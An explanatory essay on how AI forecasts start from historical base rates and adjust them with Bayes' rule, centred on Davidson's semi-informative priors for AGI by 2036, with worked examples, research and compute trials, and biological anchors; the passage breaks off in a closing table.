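# AI forecasts that start from a historical base rate and adjust it for new evidence

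## How a forecast moves from a base rate to a final probability

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. If 20 of the last 100 office buildings in a city opened on time, the base rate for opening on time is 20%. Forecasters in many fields start from a base rate and adjust it for what they know about the current case. Several well-known forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) take a starting probability from the history of technology, economic growth or extinction, then adjust it for facts about AI.

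In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) used the record of other ambitious technologies to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, meaning programs that do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. David Roodman (2020), and Davidson in a second 2021 report, asked whether the long record of world output points towards explosive growth, meaning growth of more than 30% a year. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord compared the risk from AI with the much smaller risk from natural catastrophes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, in which superforecasters (people with top records in short-range forecasting contests) debated with subject experts. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) revised an earlier forecast of when AGI, or something close to it,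 would arrive. The members of the AI Futures Project, a small research group, also revised their forecasts between 2018 and 2026. A forecaster's timeline is the probability distribution over the arrival date, or the median of that distribution, the date by which arrival is as likely as not.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose a company has ordered one of those office buildings and wants to know whether it will open on time. Before the company learns anything about this particular site, a sensible estimate is 20%. This is the prior, the probability before considering a given piece of evidence. Then the company learns that the builders finished the foundations on schedule. The city's records show that builders did this for 60% of the buildings that opened on time and 20% of the buildings that opened late.

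Of 100 past buildings, 20 opened on time, and 12 of those had foundations finished on time. The other 80 opened late, and 16 of those had foundations finished on time. So 28 buildings had foundations finished on time, and 12 of those 28, or 43%, opened on time. This 43% is the posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counting, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 20% is 0.2/0.8, or odds of 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, here 60% divided by 20%, or 3. The rule is then

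posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, writing H for the hypothesis, E for the evidence and a vertical bar for "given",

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

For the office building, multiplying the starting odds of 0.25 by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 0.75. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them to a probability, which is 0.75/1.75, or about 43%.

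Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, not the size of either. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a medical example in which one patient in five is sick and a test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The ratio is again 3 and a positive test again leads to a probability of 43%, even though 90% is higher than the builders' 60%. A fact that was nearly certain to turn up either way has a ratio close to 1 and should barely change the forecast, however striking it is. An impressive new AI system is evidence for early AGI only to the extent that such a system would have been less likely to appear by now if AGI were far off.

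The same likelihood ratio also moves different priors by different numbers of percentage points. A ratio of 3 takes 1% to about 3%, 20% to 43%, and 80% to 92%. Someone who goes from 1% to 3% has reacted to the evidence as strongly as someone who goes from 20% to 43%, although the first change looks trivial. Evidence against a hypothesis has a ratio below 1, and a ratio of one third undoes a ratio of 3. Dividing a forecaster's posterior odds by their prior odds gives the likelihood ratio implied by their update.

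A forecaster can sometimes use the same fact either to choose a narrower reference class or as evidence for adjusting the base rate. Mortality figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) illustrate this. Of the 275 million Americans alive at the start of 2000, about 2.4 million died that year, or 0.87%. Among the 16.6 million aged 75 or over, 1.36 million died, or 8.2%. If a forecaster learns that a randomly chosen American was 75 or over, they can switch to the narrower class and use 8.2%, or start from 0.87% and treat age as evidence. People aged 75 or over made up 57% of those who died and 5.6% of those who lived, so this evidence multiplies the odds of death by about 10, which again raises 0.87% to 8.2%. Starting from 8.2% and then multiplying the odds by 10 would count age twice and give about 47%.

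### Why AI forecasts borrow their starting numbers

The two routes agree in the mortality example because somebody counted the deaths in both groups. For the events in AI forecasts, there are no past occurrences to count. The field of AI dates from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, and one could treat each year since then as an attempt at AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that by 2021 there had been 65 attempts and no successes, so the observed frequency was zero. Using zero as the probability would rule out anything that has not already happened.

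The other questions also lack a direct precedent. AI has never caused human extinction or explosive economic growth, so each forecaster takes a prior from past events that seem similar enough: inventions, species extinctions, and earlier accelerations in growth.

Forecasters must judge which past cases are similar enough to count, and calculating a base rate from those cases doesn't make the judgement any more certain. Davidson describes all his arguments from reference classes as fairly weak, and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. For small probabilities, a factor of three changes the odds as much as learning that the foundations were finished on time did in the office building example. Two people can therefore disagree by that much before either has looked at any AI system.

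Forecasters also have to decide what to count as an attempt. Many measure effort by computation rather than calendar years, because a year of AI research in the 1960s involved far fewer people and far weaker machines than a year does now. Developers train an AI system by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which is a speed, but in these forecasts FLOP is a total. The totals are so large that forecasters write them as powers of ten. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses a thousand times as much computation as a run of 10²³. Better algorithms can get the same performance from fewer operations, and effective compute accounts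 for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency. For example, twice the FLOP with algorithms three times as efficient is six times the effective compute.

### Three operations called "updating"

Forecasters usually say they have "updated" when a published probability or date changes. They use the word for three kinds of change that need different checks: multiplying by a likelihood ratio, changing the reference class or the model, and accounting for time that has passed without the event happening.

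Updating, in the strict sense, means multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the new evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Very few AI forecasters write the two probabilities down, but some of their revisions clearly have this form. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mostly to results from newly released models. The evaluation group METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months, and he revised that to every 4 months. Such results are more likely if automation is near than if it is decades away, so he was right to move the date earlier, but without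 the two likelihoods it is harder to tell whether he should have moved it by a year and a half.

Some evidence that an event is approaching also helps bring it about. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) makes this point about AI systems becoming more useful for AI research, which suggests that later milestones are closer and also speeds up the research that leads to them. A forecaster can adjust for both effects, provided they are separate in the calculation.

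A forecast can change without new evidence if the forecaster changes the reference class or the model. Davidson estimates the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4% if each calendar year counts as one attempt, 8% if each 1% rise in total research effort counts as one, and 15% if each 1% rise in the computation used for the largest AI systems does. All three estimates use the same history, in which AGI has not been developed. A reader who mistook the 4% for a prior and the 15% for a posterior would wrongly infer that new evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4 had raised the estimate.

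Changing a forecasting model can move a forecast date by years. When the AI Futures Project replaced its model in December 2025, its expected date for full coding automation moved about three to five years later. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes much of the delay to the new model's assumption that AI would speed up research less before that point. The change may well have been an improvement, but judging it requires comparing the old assumptions with the new ones. A likelihood ratio calculated backward from the two dates would not help.

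A forecast can also change because the question has changed. Cotra revised her forecast in 2022 partly because of new evidence that AI was progressing surprisingly fast, and partly because she lowered the bar for what counts as "transformative" AI. A lower bar brings the forecast date forward even if the forecaster's view of the technology stays the same.

A forecast with a fixed deadline also loses probability each year that the event fails to happen. Davidson calculated in advance that his 8.0% probability of AGI by 2036 would fall to 4.6% if nobody had built it by 2025. This update also follows Bayes' rule, but the original forecast already determines the likelihood ratio, regardless of the quality of AI systems. If AGI will not arrive by 2036, its absence in 2025 was certain. If it will arrive by 2036, the probability of its absence in 2025 is the share of the original 8.0% that lay in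 the years after 2025. That share is the likelihood ratio, and Davidson's two figures imply that it is about 0.55.

Part of such a drop comes from having fewer years left, and part from learning that the problem is harder than it looked. When the yearly chance starts low, each year without AGI lowers it only slightly. In Epoch AI's example, someone who is very unsure how hard AGI is starts with a chance of 1 in 100 per year and lowers it to 1 in 200 after a hundred years without AGI. By the same formula, five years without AGI lower it only to 1 in 105. So a forecast of AGI "by 2036" can fall quickly, while a forecast of AGI "within the next ten years", renewed each year, barely changes.

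Davidson offered the 4.6% to readers who believed, in 2021, that the AI systems of the day were too weak for AGI to arrive within five years. He used a calculation based on elapsed time in place of a judgement about evidence. This is a reasonable shortcut, but anyone who adopts the 4.6% for that reason should not lower it again in 2025 to account for the five years that have passed.

A forecaster's median date can stay the same even when the forecast behind it has changed. Each year that passes without AGI rules out the earliest dates in a forecast, which moves the median later if nothing else changes. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in both December 2022 and January 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Either he had given 2023 and 2024 almost no chance to begin with, or something else moved his median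 earlier and roughly cancelled the effect of those two years passing.

Real revisions often mix these operations, and forecasters do not always keep track of how much each one contributed. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved his AGI median from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024, partly because an early version of a new model gave shorter timelines than he expected and partly because AI systems scored higher than he expected on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering. He writes that he has forgotten why he moved it from 2038 to 2035 earlier that year, though he thinks it had something to do with spending time around people with shorter timelines. A revision can also look small because several changes have cancelled out. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) reported dates only slightly earlier than before, although its members had added two new methods of estimating when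 AI will automate coding, allowed for the time it takes to retrain a model, and restated all their forecasts as conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible.

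## Turning the history of technology into a prior for AGI

Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year AI research began. Each year this person hears how much effort researchers are putting into AI and whether they have built AGI yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. The person also knows that most experts think AGI is possible in principle, and may use common sense and the history of other technologies. Davidson's forecast is the probability this person should give in 2021 to AGI by the end of 2036. He chose 2036 so that readers could compare his answer with a 2016 statement by Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Davidson worked. Karnofsky saw a better than 10% chance of "transformative" AI within 20 years.

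The method is easiest to follow in the version where each calendar year of research counts as one attempt at AGI, or trial.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same chance p of rising each day, that nobody knows p, and that at the outset every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives, after s successes in n trials,

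P(success on the next trial) = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After three sunrises in three days, it gives a 4/5 chance of a fourth, whereas the raw frequency would give certainty.

For AGI, the years 1957 to 2020 are 64 failures and no successes, so the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for 2021. If that year fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The probability of failing in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is

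65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%,

which leaves 20% for AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956 before any research had happened, would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. Anyone at the time could have known that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. The 64 failures since then have lowered the estimate a lot, but it started so high that it is still too high. Other standard ways of expressing ignorance do little better. The Jeffreys prior, for example, gives 82% for the first ten years.

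Laplace's rule also gives different answers depending on the length of each trial, and nothing about AI research makes one year the right length. The chance of AGI in the first ten years would have been 99% with one-month trials and 83% with two-year trials.

### A lower starting point

Davidson keeps the fixed but unknown chance p and changes the forecaster's initial beliefs about it. He replaces Laplace's flat distribution with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Choosing a curve amounts to choosing how many imaginary successes (which Davidson calls "virtual successes") and imaginary failures to add to the record before the research starts. Laplace added one of each.

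Let v be the number of virtual successes and f the number of virtual failures. The chance of success on the very first trial is v/(v + f). Davidson calls this the first-trial probability, and it is convenient to write it as 1/N. After n real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is v/(v + f + n). Dividing the top and bottom by v gives

E(p) = 1/(N + n/v),

where E(p) is the expected value of p, the probability that a forecaster should give to the next trial. Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1.

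For most of his estimates Davidson sets v to 1, which makes the sums easy. The chance of success on the next trial is then 1/(N + n), so the chance of failure is (N + n − 1)/(N + n). The chance of failure on the trial after that is (N + n)/(N + n + 1). In the product of m such terms everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, and m failures in a row have probability (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m). Therefore

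P(success within the next m trials) = m/(N − 1 + n + m).

Davidson's central value for the first-trial probability is 1/300. After 64 years without AGI and with 16 years to go, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/2, the same formula gives Laplace's 20%.

A first-trial probability of 1/300 is hard to judge directly, but setting n to zero shows that it implies a forecaster in 1956 should have given AGI a 25% chance within 100 years and a 50% chance within 299. Starting from the 25% also removes the problem of choosing a trial length. A forecaster who is confident in that figure can count in years or months and get practically the same forecast, because shorter trials have a smaller first-trial probability.

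The full distribution over arrival dates is a beta-geometric distribution. Seen from 1956, and still with v = 1, the probability that AGI first arrives on trial k is

P(k) = (N − 1)/[(N − 2 + k)(N − 1 + k)].

The prior has a very long tail. With N = 300, it gives an 11% chance that AGI takes more than 2,500 years and a 6% chance that it takes more than 5,000. Davidson wanted the long tail because he was very unsure how hard AGI is to develop.

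### The four reference classes

The 1/300 is where the history of technology comes in. Davidson looked at four reference classes and asked what first-trial probability each would suggest.

He considered the most relevant class to be ambitious technologies that experts think feasible and that a serious field of science or engineering is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. An optimistic reading gives such a field a 50% chance of reaching its goal within 50 years, which makes the first-trial probability 1/50. His conservative reading gives it a 25% chance within 100 years, which makes the probability 1/300. He also set a floor of 1/3000, because anything lower would give a well-funded field less than about a 3% chance of achieving one of its central aims in a century, which he found too pessimistic.

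Technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 provide a check on the method. If AGI deserves a high first-trial probability, so do other transformative technologies with a research field behind them, and the forecaster could end up predicting a large number of them. Davidson supposed that there were ten such projects and expected fewer than 0.5 successes among them in a decade, which led him to cap the first-trial probability at 1/100. The arithmetic works for projects that have already been running for a century. By then the annual probability has fallen from 1/100 to 1/200, so ten projects produce an expected 0.5 successes per decade. Expecting only 0.25 successes lowers the cap to 1/300. Davidson gave these exact numbers very little weight.

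The third class is technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson assumed that there had been two, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI can't be more likely than transformative technology in general, so the resulting rate of 1/130 is again a ceiling. Two cases are a very small sample, and he concedes that perhaps no past technology had an impact comparable to AGI's.

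The best data come from mathematics. AI Impacts, a research group, studied how long notable conjectures stay open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of work. Davidson still considers this the least informative reference class because he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

He combined the four by judgement and settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, leaning towards the upper end. He wrote that if he had to pick a number, it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher".

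History only partly determines the figure of 1/300, which matches the conservative reading of the most relevant class. The projects of 2020 and the transformative technologies give only upper limits, so they don't show how far below 1/100 the answer lies. Taking the 75-year median from his list of successes at face value would have given Davidson about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, and using the rate for mathematical conjectures would have given 6.4%. He went lower than both, partly because AGI may be harder than anything on his list and partly because the list includes only technologies that somebody eventually built.

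The selection problem is serious because a list of successes can show how long successful fields took, but not how often fields fail. Davidson says his conservative estimate tries to adjust for this. It raises the median from 75 years to 299, but his data don't determine the size of that correction, which could easily be too small or too large. He suggests that someone could do better by listing goals that were as central to other fields as AGI is to AI and counting how many were reached. He would also like to see how the method would have performed on the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter.

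Davidson reports that his reviewers proposed other reference classes, including hard business problems, the time from first conceiving a technology to realising it (for flight, from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers), and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. He was not sure what first-trial probabilities these classes would imply. The ancient ambitions would presumably lower the estimate, though people did achieve one of them, flying to the moon.

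### What 64 years of failure change

The first-trial probability affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. The table uses the formula above to compare two 16-year periods, one at the start of AI research and one after 64 failures.

| First-trial probability | Chance, seen from 1956, of 64 failures in a row | AGI in the first 16 years | AGI in 2021–2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
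| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 94% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 98% | 0.53% | 0.52% |

A forecaster who started with a 1/2 chance of AGI per year would find six decades without it astonishing and lower the forecast sharply. If the starting chance was 1/300, those decades are roughly what one would expect, so the chance per year falls only to 1/364, and the chance over 16 years falls by less than a percentage point. A forecast that started at 1/1000 barely changes.

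Davidson points out that, because of the past failures, the chance of AGI by 2036 cannot exceed 16/(64 + 16), or 20%, however high the first-trial probability. The failures also explain why a tenfold increase in the first-trial probability, from 1/1000 to 1/100, raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only sixfold, from 1.5% to 8.9%.

Sceptics often argue that AGI is unlikely to come soon because people have tried to build it for decades without success. In Davidson's framework, this track record can justify lowering a very high estimate, but it can't justify an estimate of 1%. Someone who says 1% must already have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries. That view may be reasonable, but it needs a separate argument.

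The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years of work then fail. With one virtual success, the estimated chance per year falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success, it falls to 1/600. Davidson thinks this drop is far too large, since 50 failures are not very surprising when the chance is 1/100 per year. With ten virtual successes, the estimate falls only to 1/105, and even after 100 failures it is still 1/110. This drop seems too small to him, because 100 years of failure would happen only about 37% of the time if the chance were 1/100 per year.

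A forecaster should use more virtual successes if AGI closely resembles one class of projects that were all about equally hard, and fewer if the possible comparisons conflict. The comparisons for AGI conflict a good deal, and Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving from 1 virtual success to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%. With 1/100, the same change lowers it from 8.9% to 6.4%.

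The start date, which Davidson calls the regime start-time, determines how many failures to count. The obvious choice is 1956. One could also start in 2000, by which time $1 billion could buy roughly as much computing power as a human brain has, or in about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting in 2000 gives 4.8% and starting in 1650 gives 2.3%. Someone might even argue that people have been trying to automate their work since society began. Counting every year since 5000 BCE as a failed trial lowers the estimate to 0.22%.

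That last figure gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as 2015. Davidson corrects for this by giving early years less weight, in proportion to world population, economic growth or technological progress. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as 139 to 220 trials, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 3%. Even someone who gave AGI a 50% chance on the first trial in 5000 BCE, and then updated on all these failures, would put that chance at 5% to 7%.

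Disputes about the start date amount to disputes about the first-trial probability. With one virtual success, a forecaster who starts at 1/100 in 5000 BCE and counts 139 failures before 1956 has the same beliefs in 1956 as one who starts that year at 1/239, and both will update in the same way afterwards. It doesn't matter much which description a forecaster uses, as long as they don't lower the first-trial probability because of the early failures and then count those failures as well.

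Failure to develop AGI can also be evidence that it is impossible. If a forecaster in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise used a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance that it is impossible would have risen to 23% by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 3.2%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, the chance that AGI is impossible would have risen to 67% by 2020. Davidson finds it implausible that a few decades of failure should count so heavily against AGI being possible, and he takes this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

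### Is AI research a series of trials?

An obvious objection is that scientists build on earlier results, so the chance of success should start near zero and rise. The formula instead makes 1957 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, which Davidson accepts is unrealistic. A crude fix is to start counting later, for example in 1966 if the first ten years had no chance of success, and he proposes a different model as a better one.

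AGI may require several separate achievements, such as human-level vision, language and planning. In the conjunctive model, each achievement has its own first-trial probability and its own run of failures, and AGI arrives when the last of them does. If the achievements are independent, the chance of AGI by a given date is the product of their separate chances. For example, if AGI requires two achievements, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100, each has about a 50% chance of happening within a century. AGI then has about a 25% chance, the same as if it required a single achievement with a first-trial probability of 1/300.

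Holding the chance of AGI over the century at 25%, Davidson found that requiring more achievements raises the chance of AGI by 2036, from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. This surprising increase occurs because AGI is very unlikely in the first few decades if it needs many achievements, so later decades must have a larger share of the 25%. A model in which researchers must complete ten steps in order behaves similarly. After about 50 years, its yearly chance of success overtakes that of the simple model, and the two then stay within a factor of two of each other.

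One could object to holding the 25% fixed, since a technology with many parts is less likely to arrive within a century. Davidson answers that he had already allowed for this when he chose a number as low as 1/300. This is fair, but a reader who raises the 1/300 for other reasons has to make the allowance again.

The result also depends on the isolated forecaster not knowing how many achievements are still missing in 2020. For all they know, only one remains. Suppose they learned that three independent achievements were still missing after 64 years of trying. Even with Laplace's generous starting point of 1/2, each would have a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, and all three together would have a 0.8% chance. That calculation depends just as much on the assumption of independence. It would give the same 0.8% if researchers had already managed 997 other achievements, although most people would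 take so much success as a sign that the last three were within reach.

Davidson's more general defence is that the choice of distribution matters less than its inputs. Suppose someone used a different distribution but agreed with him about how hard AGI looked in 1956, how much the failures count, and how fast research is growing. He expects that their estimate for 2036 would be within a factor of two of his. He admits that his argument for this is not watertight, and he examined eleven other distributions only briefly. Even so, a factor of two is small compared with the effect of uncertainty in the first-trial probability, which changes the estimate by a factor of six within his preferred range.

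A commenter on Epoch AI's explainer of the method went further and called the prior useless because there is no clear-cut first trial to which a sensible probability could be assigned. That is true if the first trial is taken literally, but the first-trial probability also represents a belief about the first century of research. People can debate whether 25% was a reasonable chance of success in that century without identifying a first trial.

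Davidson thinks the method would not make the philosopher's stone look likely, because the inputs would be different. Alchemists started much earlier, so there are more failures to count. No serious scientific field is now trying to make the stone, and a forecaster should give far more weight to its being impossible. The answers for AGI and alchemy therefore differ only because someone judged the two cases to be different, and the formula would not correct a mistake in that judgment.

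Four academics commented on the work: the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser (jointly), the economist Robin Hanson, and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. In his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), Hanson complained that the key assumptions were scattered through the paper and hard to find. He was reviewing a draft, and the published version opens with a table of the main inputs. His complaint still matters when readers see the 4% on its own, because the figure looks like a historical frequency but comes mostly from the choice of 1/300.

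Hájek and Strasser objected that an overall estimate of 7.3% was too precise for such vague inputs, and thought a wider range was appropriate. In the published report, Davidson rounds his estimate to 8%, gives a range of 1% to 18%, and says he doesn't consider anything beyond the first significant figure meaningful.

Another reviewer was uncomfortable with using a single probability distribution. A coin known to be fair and a coin of completely unknown bias both get a 50% chance of heads, although we know much more about the first. The virtual successes partly address this objection, since two forecasters who both start at 1/100 can differ in how readily they will change their minds. But that difference disappears once the forecast is reduced to one number. For calendar-year trials, the range from 1.5% to 8.9% is a better guide to what Davidson's reference classes support than the 4.2% in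 the middle.

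## Adjusting the AGI prior for research effort and computing power

Treating AI as a typical research field, Davidson estimates a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of his work, he then adjusts for the unusually fast growth in the field's inputs. This raises the estimate to 8% when trials are defined by research effort and 15% when they are defined by compute.

### Research trials

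A research trial is a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers have spent on AI. After 10,000 researcher-years, the next trial takes another 100, and after 100,000 it takes another 1,000.

The reason for using percentages comes from a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt = δLA^φ.

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers at work, δ is a constant, and φ describes how much earlier progress helps or hinders later research. If φ is below 1, the solution is A = kR^(1/(1−φ)), where R is total researcher-years so far and k is another constant. Each 1% rise in R then raises A by a fixed percentage, about 2% if φ is 0.5. Davidson also assumes that every 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so the chance is also constant for every 1% rise in R.

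There is good evidence that φ is below 1. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant rate. If φ were 1 or more, the extra researchers should have made technology improve faster and faster. The assumption about equal chances is a judgement that suits someone who doesn't know, even to within a few factors of ten, how much research AGI will take. Davidson rejects the obvious alternative, counting every researcher-year as one trial, for two reasons. In a growing field it concentrates the probability in a narrow period, and it implies that after a thousand years of growing effort and no AGI, a forecaster should be just as hopeful about the next year as before.

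He then needs a first-trial probability for the new kind of trial. He derives it from the 1/300 he already has, rather than from the number of researcher-years earlier technologies took. He asks how fast a research field would have to grow for the calendar-year forecast to be reasonable, and settles on 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. He then sets the new first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% gets the same forecast as it does under the calendar-year method. Only growth above 4.3% raises the forecast, which avoids double-counting growth that past technologies also had.

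His estimate for AI is 11% a year. A year of 11% growth contains ln 1.11/ln 1.043, or 2.48, times as many trials as a year of 4.3% growth. The 64 years of failure therefore count as 159 typical years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. Putting these into the calendar-year formula gives

40/(299 + 159 + 40) = 8.0%.

There are two and a half times as many trials, but the probability less than doubles, because fast growth adds past failures as well as future chances. If a field has grown at a constant rate since 1956 and continues to do so, the trials from 2021 to 2036 are a fifth of the total through 2036, whatever that rate is, so the 20% ceiling on the calendar-year forecast applies here too.

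Both growth rates are open to dispute. None of Davidson's sources directly measured growth in the number of AI researchers. The 11% comes from the number of peer-reviewed AI papers, which rose by an average of 11.4% a year over two decades. Other sources suggest annual growth of 3% to 21%, which would give forecasts of 3.2% to 11%.

The 4.3% baseline is harder to defend, because large, slow-growing fields dominate the American total. Davidson notes that smaller fields may typically grow faster, which would justify a higher baseline. With the same evidence about AI, doubling the baseline to 8.6%, about the top of the range for individual fields in his data, lowers the forecast to 5.1%. That removes about three quarters of the increase from 4.2%.

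The start date and the number of virtual successes also matter more here than they did for calendar years, because there are more failures to count. Starting in 2000 raises the forecast from 8% to 10%, and using half a virtual success lowers it to 6%. Davidson treats these two changes as cancelling out. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 per calendar year and 16% growth, the high-end forecast is 15%, or 25% with a start date of 2000.

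### Compute trials

A compute trial is a 1% rise in the computation used for the largest training run so far. Davidson would ideally have counted all the computation used in AI research, but this is harder to measure and forecast.

To get a first-trial probability, he has to relate growth in research to growth in computing power. He assumes that one doubling of total research has the same chance of producing AGI as five doublings of the largest training run. The five comes from an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, which found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given level of performance 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 doublings of efficiency. If research was growing at 11% a year, total researcher-years doubled about once in the same period.

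The evidence for this important number is thin. It comes from one benchmark and leaves out other research work, such as inventing new kinds of model. Davidson says the true figure may be higher for that reason, which would lower the forecast. He also concedes that, strictly speaking, his isolated forecaster isn't allowed to know the result.

In the calendar-year formula, a first-trial probability of 1/300 has the same effect as 299 years of failure. At 4.3% annual growth, total research multiplies over 299 years by e^(299 × ln 1.043), or e^12.6, which is 18.2 doublings. With five doublings of compute for each doubling of research, this equals 90.8 doublings of compute, or 27.3 factors of ten. A forecaster in 1956 would have given even odds that AGI would arrive before the largest training run had grown by 27.3 factors of ten.

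Davidson starts counting from the computation that $1 could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by 11 factors of ten. The largest training run he knew of was for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, which used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $4.6 million. Going from $1 to $4.6 million is another 6.7 factors of ten, so the failures amount to 17.7. If the largest run grows by a further D factors of ten by 2036, the chance of AGI is

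P = D/(27.3 + 17.7 + D) = D/(45 + D).

Davidson expects the price of computation to fall another 100-fold by 2036, following a tentative projection by Cotra, then his colleague. That contributes 2 to D, and the rest depends on spending. His conservative assumption is that the most expensive run by 2036 will cost $100 million. He calls this conservative because spending on the largest runs rose more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. The assumption implies growth of 3.34 factors of ten in 16 years, and the largest runs have since grown much faster than that. His aggressive assumption is $100 billion, the high end of Cotra's tentative forecast, which he thinks is plausible only if earlier investments show large returns. He uses $1 billion for his final estimate.

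At $100 million, D is 3.34 and the formula gives 6.9%, which matches the 7% in Davidson's table. At $100 billion, D is 6.34 and the formula gives about 12%. Davidson's table has 13%, but he uses 12% in a footnote. The table for the aggressive assumption is also headed "$100 million", which should be "$100 billion". In another footnote, he puts the fall in price since 1956 at 13.5 factors of ten instead of 11. The extra failures would lower the two results only slightly, to 6.6% and 11.8%.

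The exchange rate between computing power and research matters more. With spending of $100 million, the chance of AGI is 13% if one doubling of compute is worth one doubling of research, and 4.4% if it takes ten doublings of compute to match one of research. Davidson remarks that rapid growth in computing power could overcome even extreme initial scepticism. Someone who started at 1/3000 per calendar year, which implies a 0.5% chance of AGI by 2036, could end up at 8.1% if spending reached $100 billion and the exchange rate were one to one. At Davidson's preferred rate of five to one, the same sceptic would reach only 2.1%.

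Averaging the conservative and aggressive results gives 9.5%, well short of the 15% he reports for compute trials. The rest comes from biology.

### Brains, evolution and a later start

Davidson offers alternative priors based on estimates of how much computation nature needed to produce human intelligence. His colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that matching the human brain takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 30. Davidson also uses Cotra's estimate that animals' nervous systems performed a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP over evolutionary history.

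The lifetime anchor keeps the 1956 start and gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time the largest run reaches 10²⁴ FLOP. This replaces the 27.3 in the formula with 18.2, the number of orders of magnitude between the starting point and 10²⁴ FLOP.

The evolutionary anchor gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 10⁴¹ FLOP but starts counting failures only at 10²¹ FLOP. Davidson reasons that the first AGI will probably need at least as much computing power as a brain, and that developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to get it working. Running at a brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for two weeks, or about 10⁶ seconds, takes 10²¹ FLOP. If AGI was impossible below that level, decades of failure with weaker machines are no evidence of how hard AGI is above that level. The prior then carries as much weight as failure across 20 factors of ten, and GPT-3 was only 2.5 factors of ten past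 the start.

| How the prior is set | Prior, in factors of ten | Failures by 2020 | AGI by 2036 at $100 million | At $1 billion | At $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate of five to one | 27.3 | 17.7 | 7% | 9% | 12% |
| Lifetime anchor | 18.2 | 17.7 | 9% | 11% | 15% |
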